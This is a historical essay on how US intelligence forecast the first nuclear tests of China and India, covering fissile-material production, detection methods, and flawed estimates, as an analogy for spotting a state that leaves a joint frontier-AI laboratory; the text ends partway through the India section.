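# Intelligence warning before the nuclear tests of China in 1964, India in 1974 and North Korea in 2006

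## What foreign governments can see of a nuclear weapons programme

An intelligence warning is an advance judgement that an event may happen, stated clearly enough for a government to act on. The quality of warning varied a good deal before the first nuclear tests of China, India and North Korea. The United States announced seventeen days before China's test of 16 October 1964 that an explosion might come soon, although its intelligence agencies had formally judged in August that China would probably not test that year (Burr, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, 2014). India's test of 18 May 1974 caught the United States by surprise. North Korea announced its test of 9 October 2006 six days ahead, and by then American analysts had spent two decades watching its reactor and arguing about what it was for. These cases bear on a situation that has not yet arisen,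 in which several states develop frontier AI (models at or near the most capable level of the time) in a joint international laboratory and one of them leaves, taking staff and knowledge with it. Could the others tell that it was building its own programme, and how early?

### The material and the two ways to make it

A first nuclear test requires fissile material, a device that brings the material together faster than it can blow itself apart, a place to fire the device, and an order from the country's leaders. Fissile material means plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. Making this material is most of the work. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a guide for the US Congress, ranks this stage as the hardest and, short of a test, the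 most visible.

Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. To make plutonium, engineers put natural uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. They then take the fuel out, chop it up, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. The chemistry has been public since the 1950s, but spent fuel is so radioactive that they must do this work behind shielding, with remote-handling equipment. A reactor that runs on natural uranium also needs heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons, and supplier countries control the export of both.

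The uranium route needs no reactor. Engineers instead enrich uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, typically to 90 per cent or more for a weapon. This is difficult and expensive because uranium-235 and uranium-238 have such similar chemical and physical properties, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Gaseous diffusion, which all five of the early nuclear powers developed, forces uranium gas through porous barriers. Each pass enriches the gas so little that a plant needs 3,500 to 4,000 stages to reach 90 per cent. Centrifuges, which spin the gas, need 40 to 90 stages and, on the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, between a twelfth and a twenty-fifth of the electricity. A centrifuge plant can be much harder to detect from outside because it may lack the size and heat of a diffusion plant.

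The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, uses a "significant quantity" as its planning figure for one device. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA defines it as roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out the possibility of making a device, allowing for losses in processing. A bomb probably needs less. Milan's *Arithmetic of power and plutonium* quotes the physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak, who put the plutonium needed at about six kilograms. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, repeats an earlier proposal to cut the quantities for weapon-usable material by a factor of about eight.

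There is a rule of thumb for how fast plutonium builds up. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about one gram of it per day for each megawatt of heat. For a 25-megawatt reactor that runs 250 days a year:

25 megawatts × 250 days × 1 gram per megawatt-day = 6,250 grams, or about 6 kilograms.

Whether that amounts to a bomb a year depends on how much plutonium a bomb is assumed to need. The reactor takes 240 days to make Garwin and Charpak's six kilograms, 320 days to make the IAEA's eight, and about 40 days if critics are right that the IAEA's figure is eight times too high. It also depends on the reactor's heat output, which outsiders usually have to estimate. North Korea declared that one of its Yongbyon reactors produced 5 megawatts of electricity, but in 1993 many Western analysts believed that it gave off 30 to 50 megawatts of heat, enough to make 7.5 to 12.5 kilograms of plutonium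 over the same 250 days.

All of that plutonium is still inside the fuel. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn plutonium in irradiated fuel into finished metal parts, or seven to ten days if it already had the metal. Both figures assume working plants and a tested set of non-nuclear components. A well-prepared state with a reactor and some irradiated fuel can therefore make a core in less time than a foreign government might take to commission and debate a report on the programme.

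### What each step shows

Reactors are the easiest thing to find. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, overhead infrared sensors should detect an undeclared reactor of 40 to 50 megawatts if it is above ground and away from heavy industry, and they can detect a rise of a tenth of a degree in a river's temperature. Photographs from satellites and high-flying aircraft show the site's layout and the pace of construction. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that air sampling may detect ten kilometres or more from even a small plant, judging by measurements at an American facility in South Carolina. But the sampler has to be within range, so a government generally needs to suspect the site already.

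Foreign governments might also detect a diffusion plant big enough to supply perhaps ten bombs a year by the heat it gives off. For centrifuge plants, purchases of special high-strength steel, vacuum equipment and precision machine tools are better clues. Most of these goods have innocent uses, so orders for the whole set are stronger evidence than a single order, which proves little.

States can also hide these signs. Iraq employed more than 20,000 people on a secret programme in the 1980s. At Tarmiya, its main enrichment site, the builders put up no security fence and brought in power through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. They also triple-filtered the exhaust air from one building. Foreign governments confirmed what Tarmiya was only after the 1991 Gulf War, when they noticed Iraqis moving large saucer-shaped objects there just before inspectors came. Still,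 Iraq hid the programme's size and details better than its existence.

Work on the device is much less visible. Designers can do it in small buildings, years before they have any nuclear material. An implosion device, in which explosives crush a core of plutonium or uranium, requires repeated explosive tests with bunkers, firing stands and high-speed instruments, and natural uranium standing in for the core throws out bright burning streamers. But armies developing anti-tank rounds do much the same things. The other signs are mostly changes in people's behaviour, such as physicists who stop publishing or a government that suddenly calls its scientists home, and informants or intercepted messages are likely to reveal more about these than photographs. The simpler gun-type device, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another, does not even need a nuclear test, so a state that has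 not tested may already have a bomb. The United States dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without testing it first.

Satellite photographs can show preparations for a nuclear test, such as drilling rigs, wide pipe, heavy cabling and new roads into empty country. A test above ground also usually needs a tower with instruments around it. Underground preparations are easier to disguise. In January 1972 analysts at INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, warned that India could use something like an abandoned mine, which outsiders would have trouble finding. Their note is among the documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

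Seismometers can detect a nuclear test only after the device has exploded. In 1993 existing networks could detect an explosion of 10 kilotons (equal to 10,000 tons of TNT) almost anywhere, and a coordinated worldwide network could have detected one of about one kiloton. Satellites are used to look for the double flash of a test above ground, and aircraft sample the air for radioactive gas leaking from an underground test. These methods give no warning of a test, but they can correct earlier mistakes. Washington had expected China to test a plutonium device. Burr reports that technical data collected by the US Air Force after the explosion showed that the fuel was highly enriched uranium.

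The political decision may leave no physical trace. Outsiders learn of it if one of the few people who know talks, announces it, or puts it in a message that someone else reads. Even good access may not settle whether a decision has been made. In early 1972 the United States had a source connected to the Indian prime minister's secretariat, and a run of reports so consistent that the State Department reviewed its whole position, but officials still could not agree on whether India had decided to test.

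Inspectors can go inside the buildings, but only if the state agrees. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. Inspectors mainly check that the declared material is all there. The treaty gives them no "hunting license", in the Office of Technology Assessment's phrase, to look for undeclared plants, and it does not stop a member from building up a stock under inspection and then withdrawing. China tested before the treaty existed and India refused to sign it, so of the three countries only North Korea had inspectors on its nuclear sites under the treaty.

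In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019) describes how, within months, inspectors found inconsistencies in the declaration and suspected a larger amount. The United States then gave the inspectors pictures of what looked like camouflaged waste sites. Samples from those sites might have settled the question, but North Korea refused access.

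### Capability, intention and timing

Most of these signs are evidence about what a state is able to do. Foreign governments also want to know whether the state has decided to do it, and when it will. Evidence about capability, intention or timing may reveal little about the other two.

American officials had little doubt that China wanted a bomb, but they argued about when it would have one. They knew that India could build a device but could not tell whether it would. North Korea's intentions remained unclear for years after its capability became apparent. In April 1984 the CIA concluded that the reactor under construction at Yongbyon would be able to make significant amounts of weapons-grade plutonium. Four years later, notes Froscher, a retired CIA analyst, the agency's analysts still reported no evidence that North Korea was pursuing a weapon, though they did not rule it out. That was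 a reasonable assessment in 1988, because a reactor of that kind can generate power or make bomb material, and it looks the same in a photograph either way.

Timing is the hardest of the three to forecast, because once a device and a site are ready, the date depends only on the leadership's decision. In August 1972 the agencies judged that India could produce a device between a few days and a year after deciding to. The range was presumably so wide because they knew little about the work already done, since INR had written in February that India might well have assembled one or more devices.

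### How American estimates are made

The formal record of such judgements is the National Intelligence Estimate, which the US intelligence agencies coordinate among themselves. A Special National Intelligence Estimate answers a single urgent question. In 1964 the CIA prepared these estimates with the intelligence offices of the State and Defense Departments, the Atomic Energy Commission (which ran the American nuclear programme) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). The Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA, submitted the text, and the agencies' representatives on the US Intelligence Board then concurred, dissented or abstained. The FBI's representative abstained on that August's special estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), because the subject lay outside his jurisdiction.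 All the other representatives concurred.

An estimate is a negotiated text and need not match what its signatories believe. In July 1963 Richard Ewing of INR told a colleague that an estimate about to go before the board gave the fastest plausible schedule for China's programme, and that most of the agencies' representatives privately expected slower progress. He also wanted to strike a paragraph about possible rash behaviour by Beijing. He thought it was there to let the agencies tell their readers afterwards, "we want you to remember we warned that it might."

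Readers have reason to be equally suspicious of the probability words. "Roughly even" means about 50 per cent, but a reader cannot tell from the phrase whether the analyst had strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. The agencies used it in August 1972 for the chance that India had decided to test, though the official post-mortem of 1974 (an inquiry into how the agencies had performed) found that their own evidence supported 60–40 in favour. "Better than even", which they reportedly used in November 1993 for the chance that North Korea had already produced one or two weapons, covers everything from 51 per cent to near certainty. An event that analysts "cannot rule out" may have almost any probability above zero, so the phrase is almost never wrong but gives little help to a reader who has to make a decision.

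### Help from abroad

China and the Soviet Union signed an aid agreement in 1957, and Soviet technicians worked in China until Moscow withdrew them in 1960. American agencies knew by late 1960 that Soviet help had stopped, but they were unsure how much China had received. In *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), they concluded from new photographs that China, with Soviet help, had begun a more ambitious programme in the late 1950s than earlier estimates had allowed for.

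India's plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada that used heavy water from the United States. Both suppliers attached weak safeguards. India had agreed to use the technology for peaceful purposes, and INR predicted in February 1972 that India would probably call a nuclear explosion peaceful. The State Department had told India in October 1970 that the United States could not distinguish such an explosion from a weapons test, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

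North Korean scientists trained in the Soviet Union from the 1950s, and Moscow supplied a small research reactor at Yongbyon in the 1960s. North Korea itself built the larger reactor that the CIA noticed in 1984. The United States then pressed Moscow to sell power reactors to North Korea only if it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined on 12 December 1985, and two weeks later the Soviets agreed to sell it four reactors, though the deal later fell through. CIA analysts saw North Korea's accession as a sign of peaceful intent, but warned that inspections could not stop a determined effort. The inspection agreement was due within 18 months but took until 1992, partly because the IAEA had sent North Korea the wrong documents. By the time North Korea left the treaty in 2003, Washington was also accusing it of secretly pursuing the uranium route, on evidence that analysts disputed.

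## China 1964: the forecasts written before the test

American forecasts of China's test of 16 October 1964 conflicted. The formal estimate in August was that China would not test that year, and the CIA's scientists stood by it until 15 October, the day before the explosion. Secretary of State Dean Rusk's public announcement on 29 September, however, fits the usual verdict that the test was predicted. *Atomic Tests*, published in Time the week after the explosion, had already reported that American authorities predicted it weeks in advance. Almost everyone on both sides expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium.

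### Forecasts without a reactor, 1960–62

In December 1960, American analysts forecast that 1963 was the most probable year for a Chinese test. They had very little evidence and based the date on a guess that China's first plutonium reactor would start up in late 1961. According to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a history drawn from declassified papers, the analysts assumed China would use plutonium because the earlier nuclear powers had all begun with it and because a simple plutonium bomb needed less material.

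Other forecasts were less accurate. In a February 1961 memorandum, published by Burr and Richelson (2001) in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, Air Force officers thought that China might test in late 1961. British officials disagreed with each other. According to the catalogue entry for a British file, *Pages 54-56 from FCO 371-149546* (2023), the Joint Intelligence Committee expected a test by the end of 1961, while the Department of Atomic Energy's published estimate was 1963 or 1964.

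The National Intelligence Estimate of 25 April 1962, *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962), is a good example of how analysts can get a date out of almost no evidence. They knew that China had mined uranium and that it had been building a plant to turn the ore into metal when the Soviet technicians left in mid-1960. The rest was a chain of assumptions:

- China finished the metal plant by the end of 1960 and began production early in 1961.
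- It made 30 tons of metal a month, a rate based on early Soviet experience, and so had 200 tons by about September 1961. That would fill one reactor of about 200 megawatts.
- The reactor reached full power early in 1962 and made enough plutonium for one test in about a year.
- Building the device took very little extra time, so China could test early in 1963.

Nobody had seen this reactor. The analysts thought that China would probably miss such a schedule and test later than 1963, "perhaps by as much as several years". In a footnote, the Navy's intelligence chief wrote that the chain was logical in the abstract, but that he did not believe anyone could yet make a reliable estimate. In another, his Air Force counterpart wrote that China was giving the programme enough priority to test by 1963.

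In a draft special estimate in December 1962, the agencies repeated that a test was possible in 1963 but more likely some years later. The Air Force dissented again, this time forecasting a test in 1963–64, the most accurate American forecast made that year. The US Intelligence Board shelved the draft to await more evidence, Burr notes, and the agencies never issued it.

The Air Force deserves only some credit for getting the year right, because it had first predicted late 1961 and then kept moving the date later. It argued from how much China's leaders wanted the bomb, and knew no more than anyone else about where the material would come from. But it was right that a poor country in an economic crisis could still protect one favoured project.

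### Baotou and the estimate of July 1963

In March 1963 a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane that Taiwanese pilots flew over China for the CIA, photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou in Inner Mongolia. Analysts took it for a small air-cooled reactor with its own plants for separating plutonium and shaping the metal, apparently because it resembled a French installation. Until then they had had no specific facility on which to base their forecasts of when China would test.

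The forecasters had misread the Baotou site. Burr and Richelson identify it as a fuel plant that made uranium tetrafluoride, which is used to produce enriched uranium, although Burr's later notes still mention a small power reactor there. China was building a plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, much further west, but it was years from operation.

The agencies based their special estimate of 24 July 1963, *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, on the supposed reactor. They put its capacity at about 30 megawatts, which at a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day would yield about 11 kilograms a year if the reactor ran continuously. They estimated that it could supply enough plutonium for one or at most two crude weapons a year. They could not tell from the photographs whether it was running, but believed that it could not have started before early 1962. The fuel would then need a year in the reactor,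 and cooling it, extracting the plutonium and making the device would take another 9 to 12 months. They therefore put the earliest possible test in early 1964, but expected it in late 1964 or 1965 if there were "even a normal number of difficulties".

The October 1964 test fell within that range, so the agencies' July 1963 forecast was more accurate than the one they made in August 1964. They were also lucky, because they had based the whole calculation on plutonium from Baotou, and the bomb contained no plutonium.

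The analysts still could not exclude a first explosion "at any time". A programme that used both uranium and plutonium would need far more plutonium than Baotou could supply, so they inferred that China must at least have planned other reactors. They had not found one, but it might exist and might even be running. They were right that China had planned another reactor, and it had broken ground on one at Jiuquan in February 1960, but that reactor played no part in the first bomb.

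The Americans had known for years about the more important plant, at Lanzhou in north-west China. A photograph from September 1959 showed a building some 2,000 feet long that looked like a Soviet gaseous diffusion plant, but no power supply. By June 1963 there were two transmission lines, one apparently complete, and builders had installed two of a probable 38 transformers. After measuring the floor area, analysts concluded that China would need at least twice as much space to enrich uranium to weapon grade. They judged that the plant could not do so before 1966, even if work on an extension had already begun, and thought 1968 or 1969 more likely. Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency similarly estimated that the building could hold about 1,800 compressor stages and that a weapon-grade plant needed 4,000.

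Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory weapon-grade uranium in mid-January 1964, about six months after the estimate. Taiwan's intelligence services had believed during 1963 that the plant was active, but Burr and Richelson found no sign that anyone in Washington took the report seriously. The photographs were good evidence about the plant's walls and power lines, but the analysts' view of what Chinese engineers could do inside was an assumption drawn from other countries' plants.

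### The August 1964 estimate, step by step

Lop Nor is a salt lake in the desert of Xinjiang, in the far west of China. CORONA, the main American photographic satellite programme, first covered the area in December 1961, but nobody in Washington recognised it as a future test site at the time. A photograph from April 1964 showed a tower there. On 24 July, John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, told President Lyndon Johnson that he could not predict when China would test. Satellite photographs taken on 6–9 August left almost no doubt that Lop Nor was a test site, and the agencies had a special estimate ready on 26 August.

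The estimate that the Director of Central Intelligence submitted that day contains two arguments with opposite conclusions. One is about the test site. The Chinese had marked out about 60 per cent of a circle 19,600 feet across around a 325-foot tower, and were working on bunkers near the tower and on positions for instruments. The layout suggested that they wanted to measure both the device's performance and its effects on its surroundings. From the site's appearance and the apparent pace of the work, the analysts thought it could be ready in about two months. China tested 51 days later, so this part of the estimate was very good.

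The other argument is about material. Baotou was still the only plutonium reactor that the agencies had identified. In September 1963 builders had been at work all over the site, including around the reactor building, and by March 1964 they had apparently finished the major construction. The analysts inferred that the reactor had started possibly in late 1963 and more probably in early 1964. They allowed at least 18 months, and more likely two years, from start-up to a finished device:

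late 1963 + 18 months = mid-1965, the earliest possible date.

The agencies did not spell out what follows from the figures they thought more likely. Early 1964 plus two years is early 1966.

In July 1963 the analysts had allowed 21 to 24 months for the same work, so the interval had hardly changed. The forecast moved because they had shifted the earliest start-up date by nearly two years. Closer study of Baotou had made the forecast less accurate, because they were learning more about the timetable of the wrong plant.

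The analysts also considered other sources of fissile material. China might have a second, larger reactor, begun with Soviet help and finished without it. Parts of Sichuan province were suitable for one, and nobody had photographed them. If such a reactor had started in 1962 or 1963, there could be enough plutonium for a test before the end of 1964. The analysts judged this unlikely but clearly not impossible. They thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly not supply any material, given the state of its relations with China. Censors have removed most of the estimate's paragraph on foreign supplies. Burr and Richelson suspect, from other documents, that the removed text concerned France.

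American aircraft and satellites had not ruled out a hidden reactor. They had covered much of the area around virtually every place with signs of atomic work, but only about half of the places where geography would allow a reactor. If an analyst had begun by thinking a hidden reactor as likely as not, and equally likely to be in any of the suitable places, finding nothing in half of them should have lowered the chance only to one third. The estimate should be lower than that because places already under suspicion were better covered, but it should not be negligible.

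The agencies saw that their two arguments did not fit together. They called it "incongruous" to bring a site so close to readiness without a device nearly ready to test. Installing many of the instruments more than a few weeks before a test would also be bad practice, but heavy construction was still going on, so they doubted that the Chinese had reached that stage. They suggested that China's leaders might have started early to make sure that the site did not delay the bomb, because Lop Nor was remote and poorly connected and China had few competent scientists. They also noted that large Chinese programmes often advanced unevenly, and cited the incomplete diffusion plant at Lanzhou as an example of a part that lagged behind.

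By this time Lanzhou had been making weapon-grade uranium for seven months. On 19 August, a week before the estimate, workers at Jiuquan assembled the first complete device, with its nuclear core, to check the design.

The agencies concluded that they could not be very confident, that a test before the end of the year "cannot be ruled out", and that on balance it would come later. They gave their argument about fissile material more weight than the tower at the test site. This would have been reasonable if the argument had been solid, because a test is impossible without fissile material, while a tower without a bomb is unusual but possible. But the argument assumed that China had no other source of material, and the tower was itself evidence that it had one. The agencies tried to explain the site when they could have used it to check that assumption.

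### How the warning improved

Allen Whiting, a China specialist at INR, doubted that the Chinese would have put up the tower unless they were planning a test. He had also read agents' reports of a visit to Mali by China's premier, Zhou Enlai. According to one, Zhou told the Malian leader, Modibo Keita, that China would test in October. The National Security Archive points out that Whiting, like his colleagues, did not know that the uranium plant at Lanzhou was working. He gave the test site and the agents' reports more weight than China's apparent lack of plutonium.

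Albert and Richard Latter, two prominent advisers on nuclear weapons, raised a different objection. They told Albert Wheelon, who ran the CIA's science directorate, that its analysts were "screwing up" by assuming that the first bomb would use plutonium. Wheelon took them to see McCone. According to the available accounts, they were the only people to challenge this assumption, which was wrong.

On 11 September the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, when Moscow expected a Chinese test. Dobrynin replied without hesitation that it could come at almost any time. The Soviet Union had helped to design the Chinese programme and presumably knew more than Washington about what its engineers had left behind, but the engineers had been gone for four years. Rusk noticed that Dobrynin's answer differed from what the Soviet foreign minister had told him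 earlier, and he passed it to McCone the next day. CIA analysts still wrote in the agency's daily bulletin of 19 September that the weight of American evidence favoured a test after 1964, unless China had an undiscovered reactor.

Their own director, McCone, seems to have disagreed with them by then. In mid-September he told European allies to expect a test within 30 to 60 days, or between mid-October and mid-November. However, those figures come from his *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) of 17 October, which he dictated the day after the test.

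The State Department was considering how to make the test less dramatic. One agent's report, from a member of a Malian delegation to China, gave the date as 1 October, the fifteenth anniversary of Communist rule. On 26 September Walt Rostow, the department's head of policy planning, sent Rusk a plan, *The Handling of a Possible Chinese Communist Nuclear Test* (1964). It proposed that a senior official state publicly that the United States expected a test. Officials briefing the press would mention the anniversary as a possible occasion but would not predict a test on that day, because Rostow and his colleagues did not want to commit themselves too firmly. Rostow also wanted every agency to describe the bomb in the same terms, because he thought Pentagon officials were greatly overstating its military importance.

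Whiting then leaked the story indirectly to CBS News. When reporters asked about it on 29 September, the department's spokesman read a statement from Rusk that an explosion "might occur in the near future". According to a newspaper account the next day, *Rusk Predicts Nuclear Explosion by Communist China* (1964), Rusk promised that the United States would detect and announce the test, and he pointed out that a first device was not a stockpile. Whiting later recalled that the publicity was meant to upstage Beijing and reassure China's neighbours that the Americans were watching.

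Rusk gave his public warning on 29 September even though the agencies had not changed their minds. The next day, INR reported that the intelligence community still did not expect a test on 1 October. Rusk could go ahead because a vague warning carried little risk for him. If China tested, the United States would look well informed, and if nothing happened for six months, he had named no date. An intelligence agency has less freedom because it has to write down its best estimate.

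The statement quickly reached New Zealand, where The Press ran *Chinese A-Blast Expected Soon* (1964) on 1 October. Most Asian governments took the test calmly, and Burr thinks the American campaign to prepare them may have been part of the reason. Rusk was disappointed that the world did not condemn China more. In Taiwan, however, President Chiang Kai-shek was badly shaken. He had played down forecasts of an early test from the Americans and his own intelligence service, and he now demanded attacks on the Chinese plants.

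Rusk's statement also reduced the demand for better intelligence. Johnson's advisers had proposed a U-2 flight over Lop Nor in mid-September. According to another *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) by McCone, he told a meeting on 5 October that the aircraft could get more precise information about the final stages of construction, which analysts might use to estimate the date of the test. But the flight was at the limit of the U-2's range, and he could not recommend it unless the President and Rusk had an important use for the date, and Rusk did not. According to a CIA telegram, the flight was cancelled mainly because of the risk of an incident in the month before the presidential election, but new satellite pictures and Rusk's statement had also made it less important.

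By 15 October, the CIA's scientists no longer stood by the August judgement. In a memorandum to the agency's deputy director that day, they described a double fence around the tower and noted that heavy air traffic to the area had resumed in late September after a year's gap. They had also re-examined the reactor at Baotou and found that the electric circuits it needed were in place by March 1963, so it might have started earlier than they had thought. They wrote that China could test "at any time", but still expected the test "sometime within the next six to eight months". China tested the next day, using a bomb whose fissile material did not come from the Baotou reactor.

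| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of first test | Compared with 16 October 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | US agencies | Most probably 1963 | Too early |
| February 1961 | US Air Force | Possibly late 1961 | Nearly three years early |
| April 1962 | US agencies | Probably after 1963, perhaps by several years | Right, but with no upper limit |
| April 1962 | Air Force footnote | By 1963 | Too early |
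| December 1962 | US agencies, unissued draft | Possibly 1963, more likely some years later | Too late |
| December 1962 | Air Force dissent | 1963–64 | Right |
| July 1963 | US agencies | Early 1964 at the earliest; late 1964 or 1965 with normal difficulties | Right |
| 26 August 1964 | US agencies | After the end of 1964 | Wrong |
| Mid-September 1964 | McCone | Within 30 to 60 days | Right, but recorded after the test |
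| 29 September 1964 | Rusk | "Near future" | Right, but with no date |
| 15 October 1964 | CIA scientists | At any time; within six to eight months | Right, a day ahead |

### The uranium surprise

American sensors detected the explosion at once, and aircraft flying from Japan began to collect debris. Until laboratories had analysed it, officials continued to assume that the device used plutonium. At the National Security Council on 17 October, McCone said that Baotou made about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year and could not have supplied the device alone. He suggested that Baotou and a suspected reactor near Yumen, presumably the one at Jiuquan, could together have made enough. The second reactor had apparently not been operating when a satellite photographed it in February, but it might have been shut down for refuelling. McCone did not expect Lanzhou to operate for another two or three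 years.

Three days later Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the cabinet that "to our surprise" the debris showed uranium-235. The device was an implosion design with a uranium core, which American officials recognised as quite an accomplishment. Neither McCone nor Seaborg knew where all the material had come from. On 2 November INR analysts were still puzzled, because they did not believe that Lanzhou had been running long enough to produce it and found it hard to imagine that the Soviets had supplied weapon-grade uranium. Later that month the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that Lanzhou was the source. In December a U-2 with infrared equipment confirmed that the plant was active.

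In February 1965 the agencies issued a new estimate, again titled *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*. They now thought it most likely that Lanzhou had partly enriched the uranium and that China had finished enriching it elsewhere by an electromagnetic process, but they still could not rule out a foreign source. Even after the test, they apparently believed that the Lanzhou building was too small to enrich uranium to weapon grade by itself.

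Because China had a working enrichment plant, it could become a full nuclear power sooner than Washington had supposed. The agencies had expected it to produce only one or two crude plutonium weapons a year. The Americans had also been wrong about which plant mattered most, and some of them had been discussing whether to destroy the one they thought was most important.

### Why gaps in knowledge counted against a strike

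President John F. Kennedy had taken seriously the idea of attacking China's nuclear facilities. William Foster, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled in 1964 that Kennedy used to muse about an anonymous aircraft destroying the facilities, of which "they've only got a couple". In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported on measures ranging from propaganda to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought it unrealistic for the United States to use open force alone, and the Soviet Union refused to take part.

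Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's policy planning staff, examined the options for destroying China's nuclear plants in April 1964. He thought an American air attack would need too many sorties to destroy the targets completely. Taiwan's air force was not capable of destroying them, and neither were any agents in China. A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs, parachuted in, could do great damage but could not completely destroy a plant.

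Johnson's more basic objection was that the United States might not know where all the plants were. Even if an attack destroyed all its targets, China might still be able to test within a few years, and the United States would have suffered the political damage of an unprovoked attack without eliminating the program. He thought an attack would delay the program by four or five years at best, and that China would probably rebuild underground.

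Johnson had more reason to doubt sabotage than he knew. He thought saboteurs might conceivably destroy Baotou but would find it much harder to hit Lanzhou and other sites at the same moment. He also described Lanzhou as incomplete and possibly impossible to complete. A raid on Baotou alone, the easier choice, would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou untouched, and by April 1964 China had already made the first nuclear components for the bomb. The damage might well have slowed later production, because Baotou made a compound that the uranium route needed.

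McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, doubted that a Chinese bomb mattered as little as Johnson's analysis implied. After the test, George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that Johnson had underrated both the harm a few Chinese bombs could do and how much a strike would discourage other countries from building their own. These are serious objections to Johnson's view of the stakes, but they do not address the problem of unknown targets.

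On 15 September 1964 Bundy, Rusk, McCone and the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, agreed that it would be better to let China test than to attack without provocation, and President Johnson approved. Burr and Richelson put most weight on his wish to avoid a confrontation with China. The Soviet refusal and the coming election also weighed against an attack, so poor knowledge of the sites was only one of the reasons. But if Johnson had wanted to strike, the gaps in knowledge that undermined the August forecast would also have made the target list unreliable.

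### Reading the declassified record

The estimates are much better evidence than recollection because they are dated before the test and nobody could improve them afterwards. Whiting's reasoning and the Latters' complaint come largely from interviews in the 1990s, and McCone's forecast comes from his own note after the event. All three may be accurate, but people who turn out to be right have every reason to remember it, and colleagues who were confidently wrong in private left no such accounts. Rostow's memorandum of 26 September is stronger evidence that some officials took an early test seriously, because he wrote it before he could know the outcome.

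In the August estimate, censors have cut part of the passage on the test site, nine lines on foreign suppliers and a footnote to the final sentence. They also removed a phrase, less than a line long, about Baotou in September 1963. That phrase was part of the evidence for the reactor's start-up date, on which the whole forecast depended. Readers can therefore follow how the analysts reasoned from that date, but can't judge how good their evidence for it was.

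The agencies hedged both forecasts, which makes it harder to say what they believed. In July 1963 they gave a range of dates but would not exclude a test at any time. In August 1964 they expected no test that year but would not rule one out. Defenders and critics can each quote the part that suits them. It is fairer to hold the agencies to the "on balance" judgement, which they offered as their best guess.

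Burr's later notes on the July 1963 estimate say the Baotou reactor could have started in late 1962 at the earliest, but the agencies wrote early 1962. With Burr's date, the 21 to 24 months the agencies allowed between the reactor's start and a test would put the earliest test in the second half of 1964, making their estimate look considerably more accurate than it was.

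## India 1974: what the official inquiry into the surprise found

India's test of 18 May 1974, under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan, surprised American analysts largely because hardly anyone in Washington was looking for it by then. The analysts had misjudged the date of China's test because they were watching the wrong plant, but they knew that India's plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor near Bombay and that India could test within a year of deciding to.

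The official post-mortem was the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974). William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, wanted to know why nobody had warned him. His staff was given the job within a week of the test and delivered its report in July. Censors have removed large parts of the report, but many of the cables and estimates it judged are now public. These support most of its findings, though they give less support to the complaint that analysts neglected India's intentions. The best-known finding, that the evidence justified odds of 60–40 on a decision to test, is still almost impossible to check.

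### The rumours of 1972

In late 1971 and early 1972, American intelligence received several reports that India was about to conduct a nuclear test. According to the National Security Archive, some gave January 1972 as the date, some gave only the year, and others mentioned only a programme to test a "peaceful" explosive. On 6 January 1972, the State Department asked its embassy in New Delhi what it thought of the reports.

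INR answered first, on 14 January. Its analysts thought that India would test mainly to show off its scientific skill, because it was years away from a force that could deter China. They also warned that the United States had given only a "relatively modest priority" to collecting the relevant intelligence, so an Indian effort to hide its preparations "may well succeed". INR had thus identified, 28 months before the test, the low priority that the inquiry later found to be the main cause of the surprise. Nothing in the declassified record suggests that anyone raised the priority in response to the warning.

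The embassy replied a week later that a test in the coming weeks was unlikely. But it saw "straws" pointing to an underground test at some later date, including the Indian government's public admission that it was studying how to test safely underground. In February INR wrote that it could not rule out an early test, but it thought a decision was unlikely in the next few months and might be several years off, because India knew a test would put foreign assistance at risk.

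Canadian officials knew the Indian programme best, since Canada had helped to build the CIRUS reactor. J. L. Gray, who headed Canada's atomic energy organisation, had recently visited India and talked to Homi Sethna, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission. In March 1972, Gray told American diplomats that Sethna opposed a test and that "there was no chance" of one while Sethna and the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, were in office. He also thought a test would take three or four years to prepare. India tested 26 months later, while both were still in office.

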